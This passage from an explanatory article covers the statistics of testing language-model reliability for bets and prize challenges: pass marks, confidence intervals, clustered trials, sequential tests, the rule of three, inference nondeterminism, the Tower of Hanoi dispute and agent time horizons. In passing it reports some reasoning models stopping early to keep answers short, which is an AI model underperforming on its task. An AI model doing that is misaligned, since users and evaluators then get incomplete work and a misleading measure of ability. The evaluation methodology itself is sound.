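| 2 | 30 | 81% |
| 3 | 37 | 89% |
| 4 | 44 | 93% |
| 5 | 50 | 96% |

The last row is the first in which a 95% model fails less than 5% of the time, so 45 of 50 is the smallest test that meets these requirements. It is also the pass mark for Taelin's $10,000 prize, although he may have picked it because 45 is 90% of 50.

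The two risks can differ. A false pass costs the person who bet NO, and a false failure costs the person who bet YES. *Attribute Sampling Plans* lists 5% as a common risk of rejecting a good batch and 10% as a common risk of accepting a bad one, with smaller values where a mistake is expensive. With a 5% risk of a false failure, a 10% risk of a false pass and the same two rates, 38 trials and a pass mark of 34 are enough.

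The number of trials needed rises quickly as the success rate that should pass and the one that should fail get closer. To pass a model that succeeds 95% of the time and fail one that succeeds 90% of the time, each with a 5% risk of error, a tester needs about 300 trials and a pass mark of about 279 successes. Parties who can run only 50 trials should accept a wide gap between the two rates, and agree that a model whose true rate falls between them may pass or fail by luck.

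### What common pass marks can distinguish

The table gives the chance of passing under four rules, for models with different true success rates.

| Pass mark | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50% | 84% | 94% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 of 12 | 2% | 25% | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| 18 of 20 | 0.02% | 4% | 21% | 68% | 92% |
| 45 of 50 | under 0.01% | 0.07% | 5% | 62% | 96% |

The rule of 45 in 50 works well for separating a model with an 80% success rate from one with a 95% success rate. The 80% model passes more often than not under the rule of 10 in 12, which Taelin used for his second prize. A pass on 3 of 5 shows little more than a success rate well above zero, because a model that fails half the time has an even chance of passing.

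None of these rules can certify a rate of 90%. If the pass mark is 90% of the trials, a model whose true rate is exactly 90% passes 74% of the time with 10 trials, 62% with 50 and 58% with 100. More trials don't change this much, but they do catch weaker models. A model whose true rate is 80% passes 38% of the time with 10 trials, but only 0.6% of the time with 100.

To show that a model's true success rate is at least 90%, the pass mark has to be well above 90%. With 50 trials, it would have to be 49, because a model with a true rate of 90% would reach 48 about 11% of the time. But a model with a true rate of 95% would reach 49 only 28% of the time. "At least 90%" in a bet can mean either that the model must score 90% in the test or that the result must make a true rate below 90% implausible. Taelin's rule used the first meaning, which favours the person who claims that the model can do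 the task.

### Intervals for the success rate

A confidence interval is a range of success rates compatible with the result. If someone ran the test many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, 95% of those intervals should contain the true rate. The share that do is called the coverage.

The best-known method uses the normal approximation, which treats the share of successes as if it followed a bell curve. If p̂ is the observed share, the interval is

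p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The square root is the standard error, which measures how far the observed share typically lies from the true rate. For 45 of 50, it is 4.2 percentage points, which gives an interval from 81.7% to 98.3%.

The formula takes its estimate of chance variation from the observed share, which causes trouble near 0% and 100%. A model that gets everything right has an estimated variation of zero, so the interval shrinks to the single value of 100%. Wilson's method instead asks of each possible rate p whether the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, with the standard error worked out from p. With z = 1.96, the rates that meet this condition run between

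(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 45 successes in 50 trials, the 95% Wilson interval is (0.900 + 0.038 ± 0.092)/1.077, or 78.6% to 95.7%. Its lower end is three percentage points below that of the normal approximation.

The Clopper–Pearson method, often called exact, uses the binomial formula directly. The lower end of its interval is the success rate that would give a model only a 2.5% chance of getting 45 or more right, and the upper end is the rate that would give it a 2.5% chance of getting 45 or fewer. The table compares the three methods.

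| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 81.7% to 98.3% | 78.6% to 95.7% | 78.2% to 96.7% |
| 11 of 12 | 76.0% to 107.3% | 64.6% to 98.5% | 61.5% to 99.8% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% to 100% | 92.9% to 100% | 92.9% to 100% |

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how often such intervals contain the true rate by simulating thousands of tests with known success rates and between 3 and 100 questions. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval from the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson's method or a Bayesian one, because Clopper–Pearson intervals are usually wider than necessary. For a bet, that extra width may be acceptable, since a 95% Clopper–Pearson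 interval is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem, assuming a large number of questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree that this normal approximation works for benchmarks with thousands of examples, but most bets and prize challenges use far fewer.

A Bayesian method gives a probability for each possible success rate, which is often what the parties want to know. It starts from a prior, the probabilities someone assigned to those rates before the test, and updates it with the results. If every rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible beforehand, 45 successes in 50 trials leave a 96% probability that the true rate is above 80%, but only a 40% probability that it is above 90%. A model that only just passes Taelin's test therefore probably has a true success rate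 below 90%.

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes reporting Bayesian estimates of this kind instead of pass@k, which it found gives unstable rankings with few trials. With the same flat prior, the proposed method ranks models in the same order as the plain average but also shows how uncertain the ranking is. The choice of prior matters most in short tests, so parties who want to settle a bet this way need to agree on the prior beforehand.

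### Five repeats of seven multiplications

*LLM Mental Math* (2025) is an informal test in which each model has to multiply seven fixed pairs of numbers, five times each. The pairs range from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In the June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32, and three models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 30.

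If these were 35 independent trials, the Clopper–Pearson interval for a perfect score would run from 90% to 100%. But the test contains only seven products, each tried five times. If a model is always right or always wrong on a given product, the four repeat attempts add no information, and the interval for 7 of 7 runs from 59% to 100%. The correct lower bound lies between 59% and 90%, depending on how much a model's answers to the same product vary.

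Even seven is too high a count if the claim is about large numbers. The seven products all have different sizes, so the only evidence on nine-digit multiplication is one product that each model calculated five times.

Statisticians call a group of related trials a cluster. Miller gives a standard error that allows for clusters:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)).

SE is the ordinary standard error, s_i is the score on trial i (1 or 0), and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different trials in the same cluster. If the trials in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, most of the products in the sum are positive and the adjusted standard error is larger than SE, but if the trials are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

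If a model scores 30 out of 35 and all five errors are on the same product, the ordinary standard error is 5.9 percentage points. Miller's formula gives 13.2 points, the same as for six successes in seven trials. The formula doesn't help with a perfect score, because every s_i equals s̄ and the result is zero. It is also unreliable with few clusters, and Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals were too narrow in small tests.

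Accounting for related questions can make the standard error much larger on established benchmarks. Miller found that, for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times as large as the unclustered one. On MGSM, which contains the same mathematics questions in several languages, it was nearly twice as large.

Changing the numbers in a problem doesn't make it an independent trial. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) had a small open model answer sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates variants of school mathematics problems from templates. When all 100 problems came from different templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points between sets. When ten templates supplied ten variants each, it varied by 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals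 contained the true score only 51% of the time.

A standard formula from survey research describes this loss. If each source supplies m problems, the variance of the score grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ measures how similar the results from one source are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Qiu estimated ρ at about 0.74 for the templates. With ten variants each, the factor is 7.7, so 100 problems carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. For software tasks from the same code repository, ρ was only about 0.03. A tester can estimate ρ from a small pilot test or from other models' results and widen the interval accordingly, which brought the coverage in Qiu's tests of single-attempt scores back to at least 93%.

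### More instances or more repeats

For a fixed number of trials, new instances usually give a better estimate of the average success rate than repeats. In Miller's example, a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. Trying 35 questions once each gives a standard error of 8.5 percentage points, while trying seven questions five times each gives 12.9. Repeats are useful when new instances are hard to obtain, or when the claim is about consistency on the same instance.

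*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates chance variation into prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeating the same questions reduces only the prediction noise.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured prediction noise on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks. They ran each of twelve combinations of model, software and temperature ten times on the full set. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the tasks on average, and its score typically varied by 1.0 point from run to run. The binomial formula for 500 randomly drawn tasks gives 2.1 points. That figure is higher because it includes data noise, the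 variation from drawing different tasks, whereas every run in the study used the same tasks.

A bet on a model's score on a named benchmark needs to allow only for prediction noise, but a bet on the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure also has to allow for error in how well the benchmark measures it.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove the prediction noise. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the scores varied about as much as before, and DeepSWE-preview's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4% with the same software. A tester who lowers the temperature to get a more consistent result may be testing a noticeably worse system. Miller also advises against lowering it, unless the claim is about the model at that temperature.

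If the claim is that one model is better than another, both should get the same instances, so that neither happens to get easier ones. Even with this pairing, small differences take a lot of data to detect. In an example with plausible numbers, Miller finds that detecting a gap of 3 percentage points 80% of the time takes about 969 questions.

### Drawing the instances

The calculations for a pass mark assume that the tester draws instances at random from the source named in the claim. The simplest way is to have a program generate new ones after the parties have agreed on the rules. For example, there are about 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers, so a model will almost never have seen a randomly drawn pair in training. The tester can publish the program and its random seed afterwards so anyone can check that nobody picked the instances by hand.

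Published instances are riskier because a model may have memorised the answers. The seven products in *LLM Mental Math* had been public for more than a year when the test was updated, and 12 × 12 appears in standard multiplication tables. If a model has memorised some of the answers, running more trials narrows the interval around a rate that is too high.

The answer key needs checking too. In the first version of *LLM Mental Math*, JavaScript had rounded the largest product in the key, so a correct answer could have been marked wrong. That version reported that no model had solved this multiplication. The update corrected the key but didn't rerun the older models, so the results don't show how much of the improvement is real.

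Random drawing can still produce an unusually easy or hard set. Stratifying prevents this by fixing how many instances come from each level of difficulty. Suppose half the instances in a source are easy and half are hard, and a model always solves the easy ones and solves 60% of the hard ones, for an average of 80%. It gets at least 45 out of 50 right about 4.8% of the time with random draws, but only 2.9% of the time with exactly 25 instances of each kind. A better model that solves 90% of the hard ones passes slightly more often with the stratified set, so stratifying makes both kinds of error rarer.

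A test should include easy and hard instances in the same proportions as the source, or it will measure a different success rate. The instances in Taelin's challenge took from 0 to 24 steps, although he estimated that a random row takes only 6 on average. A test that uses each number of steps equally often is therefore harder than one that draws rows at random. One entrant used a much easier test, trying to show that a prompt worked with a row that was already in its final form, so the model only had to copy it.

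### Stopping when ahead

A false pass is more likely if the tester can decide when to stop. Suppose a tester runs up to 50 trials, checks the results after every ten, and declares a pass as soon as at least 90% of the answers so far are right. A model with a true success rate of 80% then passes about 43% of the time, compared with 5% if the tester checks only after all 50 trials. Most of these passes come at the first check, because the model gets at least 9 of its first 10 answers right 38% of the time.

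Starting again after a failed set has a similar effect. If the tester may discard one failed set of 50 trials and run another, the 80% model's chance of passing rises from about 5% to about 9%.

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an ordinary confidence interval has its stated coverage only if the number of trials was fixed in advance. It instead uses confidence sequences, which are series of intervals that remain valid however often the tester looks at the results. These intervals are wider than an ordinary one would be after the same number of trials.

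Stopping early is harmless once the remaining trials can't change the verdict. Under a rule of 45 successes in 50 trials, that happens at the sixth failure or the 45th success. Stopping then saves a lot of work on weak models. A model that is right half the time reaches its sixth failure after 12 trials on average.

### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that allows the tester to stop at any time without increasing the chances of error much beyond what was agreed. After each trial, the tester calculates how many times more likely the results so far are if the model's true rate is 95% than if it is 80%. With s successes and f failures, this ratio is

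R = (0.95/0.80)^s × (0.05/0.20)^f.

Each success multiplies the ratio by 1.1875, and each failure divides it by 4. One failure therefore cancels out about eight successes.

The tester stops and passes the model when R reaches (1 − β)/α, or stops and fails it when R falls to β/(1 − α), where α is the acceptable chance of passing an 80% model and β is the acceptable chance of failing a 95% model. *Sequential Acceptance Testing*, a set of university notes on quality control, gives these boundaries as approximations. With both risks at 5%, the boundaries are 19 and 1/19, or about 0.053.

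The upper boundary limits false passes because any series of results that leads to a pass is at least 19 times as likely from a 95% model as from an 80% model. The 95% model can't pass more than 100% of the time, so the 80% model can't pass more than 1/19, or 5.3%, of the time. The same reasoning in reverse applies to the lower boundary.

Here is a run in which the model makes one mistake, on the tenth trial:

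| After trial | Successes | Failures | R | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 4.70 | Continue |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 1.17 | Continue |
| 26 | 25 | 1 | 18.4 | Continue |
| 27 | 26 | 1 | 21.8 | Pass |

Without the mistake, the model would have passed after 18 trials. If it had failed three of the first ten trials, the test would have ended and the model would have failed.

By Wald's approximations, this test averages about 19 trials for an 80% model and 28 for a 95% model, while the fixed test with similar risks takes 50. The true averages are slightly higher because R usually jumps past a boundary. The test saves fewer trials for models between the two rates, and a single run can last much longer than 50 trials. The rules should therefore set a maximum number of trials and a default verdict for runs that reach it, which changes the error chances slightly.

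A tester who uses this method shouldn't report the final share of successes as the model's success rate. The 26 of 27 in the table is 96%, but a test that stops and passes a model during a good run tends to overstate the rate. Wald's method is for deciding between two rates, and estimating the rate itself calls for a different stopping rule.

Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes a stopping rule from AISI. The software calculates a Bayesian interval as results come in and stops when the interval is narrow enough, for example 5 percentage points wide, regardless of how well the model is doing. Pilditch tried the rule on nine evaluations of about 2,000 trials each. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials, and the shortened scores differed from the full ones by 0.6 percentage points on average.

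The method requires instances in random order, because it would stop at too high a score if the easy questions came first. It runs longer when a model almost never succeeds, because a rare success may matter for safety. A narrow interval can still miss the true rate. In one of Pilditch's simulations with right-or-wrong scores, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. The method is therefore better suited to saving money on large evaluations than to settling a bet where the result is close to the pass mark.

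## When the standard is that the model never fails

The never-fails standard allows no errors at all, so one lost game or one wrong product makes the claim false. People mostly apply it to tasks that look too easy to get wrong. Tic-tac-toe is the usual example, and the standard makes good sense there because the game has a short and complete method. A computer program from 1972 played by choosing the first possible move on this list:

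1. Complete three in a row.
2. Block the opponent's two in a row.
3. Make a fork, a move that creates two threats at once.
4. Stop the opponent from making a fork.
5. Take the centre.
6. Take the corner opposite one of the opponent's.
7. Take any free corner.
8. Take any free side square.

A player who follows the list correctly never loses. Most of the rules are obvious, but rule 4 takes some thought. Suppose X holds squares 1 and 9, two opposite corners, and O holds the centre. If O takes the corner at 3, X has to block at 7, which creates threats at both 4 and 8. O has to take a side square instead, which forces X to block on the next move.

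A person who has learned the list can play all afternoon without losing, so a loss by a model suggests that it lacks the method and has only learned what sensible moves usually look like. Such a model would do well in common positions and go wrong in unusual ones, and an average of 95% could hide this. The argument is good but hard to turn into a test, because no series of games can show that a model never fails, and a model that has the method may still fail occasionally.

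### What a run of clean trials shows

Suppose a model fails each independent trial with probability f. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − f)^n. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean run, at the 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so

f ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Wang and colleagues used it in reverse, to set an upper bound on the success rate after 128 failures in a row.

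| Clean trials | Rule of three | Exact upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% |
| 50 | 6% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% |

A model that plays 20 games without a loss may still lose about one game in seven in the long run. Showing that it loses fewer than 1% of games takes 299 games without a loss. These bounds are slightly tighter than the Clopper–Pearson intervals for a perfect score because they put the whole 5% risk of error on one side.

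Gemini 3.1 Pro drew all 100 games against Rada and Lisý's perfect player, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%. It also never lost in 200 games against their two weaker opponents. Together, the 300 games lower the upper bound to about 1%, but only for games split evenly among the three opponents.

The bound never reaches zero, so a bet that a model "never loses" has to specify a number of games. A model that loses 1% of its games gets through 20 games without a loss 82% of the time, 100 games 37% of the time and 300 games 5% of the time. Whoever chooses the number of games can therefore largely decide who is likely to win the bet.

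### Checking every position

If a task is small enough, a tester can do better than sampling by checking every case. Legal play in tic-tac-toe can reach 5,478 positions, including the empty board. The game is over in 958 of them, which leaves 4,520 in which a player has to move. Counting rotations and reflections as the same position reduces the total to 765. Testing one version of each position is safe only if the program treats rotated and reflected boards like the original, and a language model may not.

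If the model always gives the same reply in the same position, only the opponent's choices lead to new positions. Suppose the model moves first. After its opening move, the opponent has eight possible replies, then six, four and two, so the model has to move in at most

1 + 8 + 48 + 192 + 384 = 633

positions. If it moves second, the figure is 9 + 63 + 315 + 945 = 1,332. A tester can therefore cover every possible game with at most 1,965 requests. If the model loses none of them, the tester has proved that it plays flawlessly with that prompt and those settings.

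The proof fails if the model's replies to the same position vary. One correct reply in a position then shows, with 95% confidence, only that the model's error rate there is below 95%. To get that bound below 1% in each of the 4,520 positions, the tester would need about 1.35 million requests, all answered correctly.

A model can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Horace He explains why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting first gives 0.1. The programs that run a language model add up long lists of numbers, and the order can depend on how many requests the server processes together, which depends on how many other people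 are using it. Occasionally the tiny difference changes which of two close tokens scores higher, and the model continues its answer from a different token.

He asked one of the Qwen models to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Replacing the relevant programs with versions that always add numbers in the same order made all 1,000 answers identical. It also slowed the system down, and a batch of requests to a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

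A tester who runs the model with such software can therefore check tic-tac-toe completely. A tester cannot do this for a model on a company's servers unless the company guarantees fixed outputs. Even then, the result may not hold for different hardware, a new software version or a reworded prompt.

### Slips and errors that come back

When a model loses, its defenders can reply that people slip too. Someone who knows the list by heart may overlook a threat while talking to a friend, and nobody would say they can't play. In Firestone's terms, the defenders are saying that the loss was a failure of performance, not of competence. The point is fair, but they can make it after every loss, so it needs its own test.

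The tester can ask for the move again from the position where the model went wrong, say 50 times, each in a new conversation. If the model repeats the losing move once or not at all, the original error was probably a slip. If it repeats the move 45 times, the error is systematic, and the model lacks whatever part of the method covers that position. The original failure shouldn't count towards the 50, because it is the reason the tester chose this position.

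An early user of o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, found what looked like a systematic error. The user beat o1 at tic-tac-toe repeatedly with the same line of play, which led to a fork. When the user encouraged it to try something else, o1 changed its moves seemingly at random and sometimes chose mirror images of moves that had already lost. In the last game it defended correctly, but then conceded when it was one move from winning.

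These games do not settle whether o1 lacked the method, because they all took place in one conversation. Each loss became part of the input for the next game, and a record of bad moves may have made more bad moves likely. Playing each game in a new conversation would have separated the two explanations. The games are also old by the standards of the field. When someone tried the same trap on the later o3-mini, it anticipated the fork at its high reasoning setting.

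The difference between slips and systematic errors matters most when the opponent can learn. Suppose model A loses 2% of its games to slips, spread over all positions, while model B always loses from one position that comes up in 2% of games. Against an opponent who varies their moves at random, both models score 98%. Against a person who has found the weak position and can steer every game towards it, A still scores about 98% and B scores 0%. A bet that lets a human opponent play as often as they like is therefore, in effect, a search for systematic errors.

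### How length multiplies errors

Even a model that very rarely makes mistakes will probably make one on a long task. The Tower of Hanoi is a convenient example because its length is easy to adjust. The player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one peg to another, with a third peg available for intermediate moves. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, and every move follows from a simple rule.

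If each move has the same chance of being right, independently of the others, the pass^k formula gives the chance that every move is right, where k is the number of moves.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 1.7% | 66% |

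A model that makes one mistake in 1,000 moves would get an excellent mark on most tests, but it would fail the ten-disk puzzle about two times in three. To solve a 20-disk puzzle half the time, it could make no more than about one mistake in 1.5 million moves.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025 the Tower of Hanoi was at the centre of an argument about whether language models can reason. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer, on this puzzle and three others. They took 25 samples per model at each puzzle size and let most models write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked each move in the final list. A solution didn't have to be the shortest, but one illegal move made it a failure, so the never-fails standard applied within each trial.

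Accuracy on every puzzle fell to zero beyond a certain size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks and began to fail at around eight. Near the size where accuracy reached zero, the models wrote shorter trains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the prompt contained the full algorithm, they failed at about the same sizes as without it. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models have limits in exact computation and do not develop general problem-solving skills.

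Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, answered within days, in a paper written largely by the model Claude Opus. Its main objections were these:

- **Output limits.** At about 10 tokens per move, a list for 13 disks no longer fits into 64,000 tokens. Some models also stopped early and said that they wanted to keep the answer short.
- **Unsolvable puzzles.** In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, it has no solution, but the simulator still scored the models as failing.
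- **The form of the answer.** Asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models almost always got it right.

Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as saying he meant his paper as obvious satire. But its objection about River Crossing was correct. Shojaee and colleagues limited that puzzle to fewer than six pairs and dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that the models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

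The objection about output limits is weaker. Lawsen conceded that the collapse comes well before the limits and suggested that models misjudge how much they can write. But in their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first error typically came within the first 100 or so of the 1,023 moves for ten disks, and around move 40 of the 255 for eight. A model that stopped early to save space would leave a correct but unfinished list, not one with wrong moves in it.

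Asking for a program changed the task, because a computer then carried out the 32,767 moves. The programs did show that the models knew the algorithm, which matters if the claim is about understanding. Lawsen also ran too few trials for reliable statistics. Apple's results still count against the narrower claim that these models could write out a long solution in one reply without an error. They are weak evidence of a general failure to reason, since a person who knows the algorithm would probably also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 handwritten moves.

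### Whether small errors explain the collapse

If mistakes were independent and equally likely at every move, the table above would explain the collapse without any special limit on reasoning. Lawsen similarly calculates that a model that gets 99.99% of its tokens right would complete 10,000 tokens without an error less than 37% of the time. Apple's data do not fit this assumption well. An error rate that made half of all attempts go wrong by move 40 would also spoil about 42% of five-disk solutions, which take 31 moves, but Claude solved nearly all of those. Claude also made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten.

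Unlucky sampling is not the main cause either. When Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, at temperature 0, it failed every eight-disk puzzle, whereas it solved 18.2% with normal sampling.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors do cause such failures, but that they build up. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to pick out the earlier tokens that matter for the next one. If attention is slightly imprecise, every token in a long and repetitive text adds a little error in a similar direction, and the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which an error can push the answer. For q = 2 it simplifies to

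accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task. The table compares this with independent errors, with both set to give 63% at a length of 100.

| Length of task | Independent errors | Errors that build up |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91% | practically 100% |
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |

When errors build up, a model looks flawless on short tasks but gets worse quickly on longer ones, which resembles a collapse. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in most cases and failed completely in one. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which made two of the three models, but the authors disclose this and have published the data.

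On other tasks, errors may still be roughly independent. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three possible curves for accuracy against task length on 10,664 agent runs. The curve for a constant chance of error per step fitted best in 28 of 36 model-task combinations. In the others, accuracy stayed near perfect up to some length and then dropped sharply. A tester can't assume either pattern in advance, so 300 short tasks completed without an error are weak evidence about a task ten times as long.

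### A million steps without an error

One way around the problem is to avoid long replies. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a follow-up from July 2025, divided the Tower of Hanoi into stages for Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of asking for all the moves at once. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, asked for one move at a time. Their puzzle had 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, and they used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't write a long train of thought.

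Each request contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position, which the software passed on to the next request. The model therefore never saw the million moves that came before, and an error could not build up over a long text. But a single wrong move would still have spoiled the whole solution, so the software put every move to a vote:

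1. It asks for the same move several times.
2. It throws away any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
3. It accepts a move as soon as that move is three votes ahead of every other.

The last rule is close to Wald's sequential test. If the model gives the right move with probability p and one particular wrong move otherwise, the right move wins a vote with a required lead of k with probability

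p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

If the model has a 99.9% chance of getting each step right (p = 99.9%) and there is no voting, the chance of completing a million moves without an error is practically zero. Requiring the winning answer at each step to lead by two votes raises that chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step.

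Like any majority answer, this method removes slips but not systematic errors. To check for them, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and it never got the same step wrong both times. In the full run, however, one step took 18 rounds of voting, far more than independent slips would explain. Very long or badly formatted answers were often wrong on the same steps, which is why discarding them helped.

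The system solved the puzzle in a million steps without an error. By the rule of three, this puts its error rate below about 3 in a million per step, with 95% confidence. If the rate were that high, another run of the same length would be error-free only 5% of the time, so this one success is weak evidence that the system would succeed every time. The formula gives a much higher chance of success, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the right move is the model's most likely choice at every step.

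The model and its harness also produced the result together. People supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, and software counted the votes and passed each new position to the next request. Meyerson and colleagues say they wanted to test how well a model executes clear instructions, separately from the insight needed to find them. Their success doesn't contradict Apple's results, because the two groups tested different claims about the same puzzle.

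### The half-life of an agent

Most real tasks don't divide into equal moves, so researchers often measure their length by the time a skilled person needs. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's time horizons on this basis. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that a very simple model explained their data well. The hazard rate is the chance that an agent fails in the next minute of the task, given that it hasn't failed yet. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of finishing a task of length t is

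S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the 50% horizon. Like a radioactive atom, the agent then has a half-life. It succeeds on half of the tasks of length h, a quarter of those twice as long and an eighth of those three times as long.

The formula also gives the horizon for any stricter standard. An agent can achieve an 80% success rate on tasks up to about a third of h in length, 99% on tasks up to 1/69 of h, and 99.9% on tasks up to 1/693 of h. An agent with a half-life of 16 hours could do 14-minute tasks at 99% and tasks of under a minute and a half at 99.9%. At 100% the horizon is zero, because any constant hazard leaves some chance of failure on a task of any length.

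Later data count against a constant hazard. Kwa and colleagues had already found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, while a constant hazard predicts three times. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that newer analyses fit a curve in which the hazard falls as the task goes on, and that Ord himself has given up the constant rate. For a given 50% horizon, a falling hazard means more failures early on, so short tasks are less reliable than they would be under a constant hazard.

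Estimates of a model's 99% horizon depend heavily on the curve used. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. A constant hazard would put its 99% horizon at about four minutes, a typical falling-hazard curve for current models at about 40 seconds, and METR's own curve at about seven seconds. Kwa and colleagues say they could not measure even a 95% horizon with confidence, so nobody should use any of these curves to settle a claim of near-perfect work.

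The overall hazard may fall because the tasks differ in difficulty, even if the hazard within each task is constant. Suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes. About 25% of all attempts fail in the first ten minutes. Of those still going after 100 minutes, only 0.7% fail in the next ten, because almost all of them are on easy tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that curves over many different tasks cannot show whether the hazard falls within tasks or only across the mix, but that repeated runs of the same tasks can.

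### Faulty answer keys

A perfect model can fail a never-fails test if the answer key has errors. If 2% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that answers 100 questions correctly gets a perfect score only 13% of the time. A perfect score on a long test with a faulty key is suspicious, because the model must have given the same wrong answers as the key, perhaps having memorized them.

The unsolvable River Crossing puzzles had this effect, since no model could have passed them. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming tasks that Bjarnason and colleagues used. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions.

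Faulty answer keys can also hide a model's real errors, because people get used to blaming the test for the last few failures. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised questions from 15 popular benchmarks to remove mistakes and ambiguities. Leading models still failed some simple questions, including school-level word problems.

The safest answer key for a bet is one that a program computes, as for multiplication or tic-tac-toe. If people wrote the key, someone should check it before the first trial. Checking only the questions that the model got "wrong" is unfair to whoever bet against the model, because corrections can then only raise the score. If a question turns out to be faulty, the tester can replace it, regardless of how the model answered it.

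### Standards that a test can settle

People who ask for a model that never fails usually want something that a test can show. If they want a very low failure rate, they can name it. For a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, each of these rules is strict enough:

| Trials | Failures allowed | A model that fails 1% of the time passes | A model that fails 0.1% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|---|
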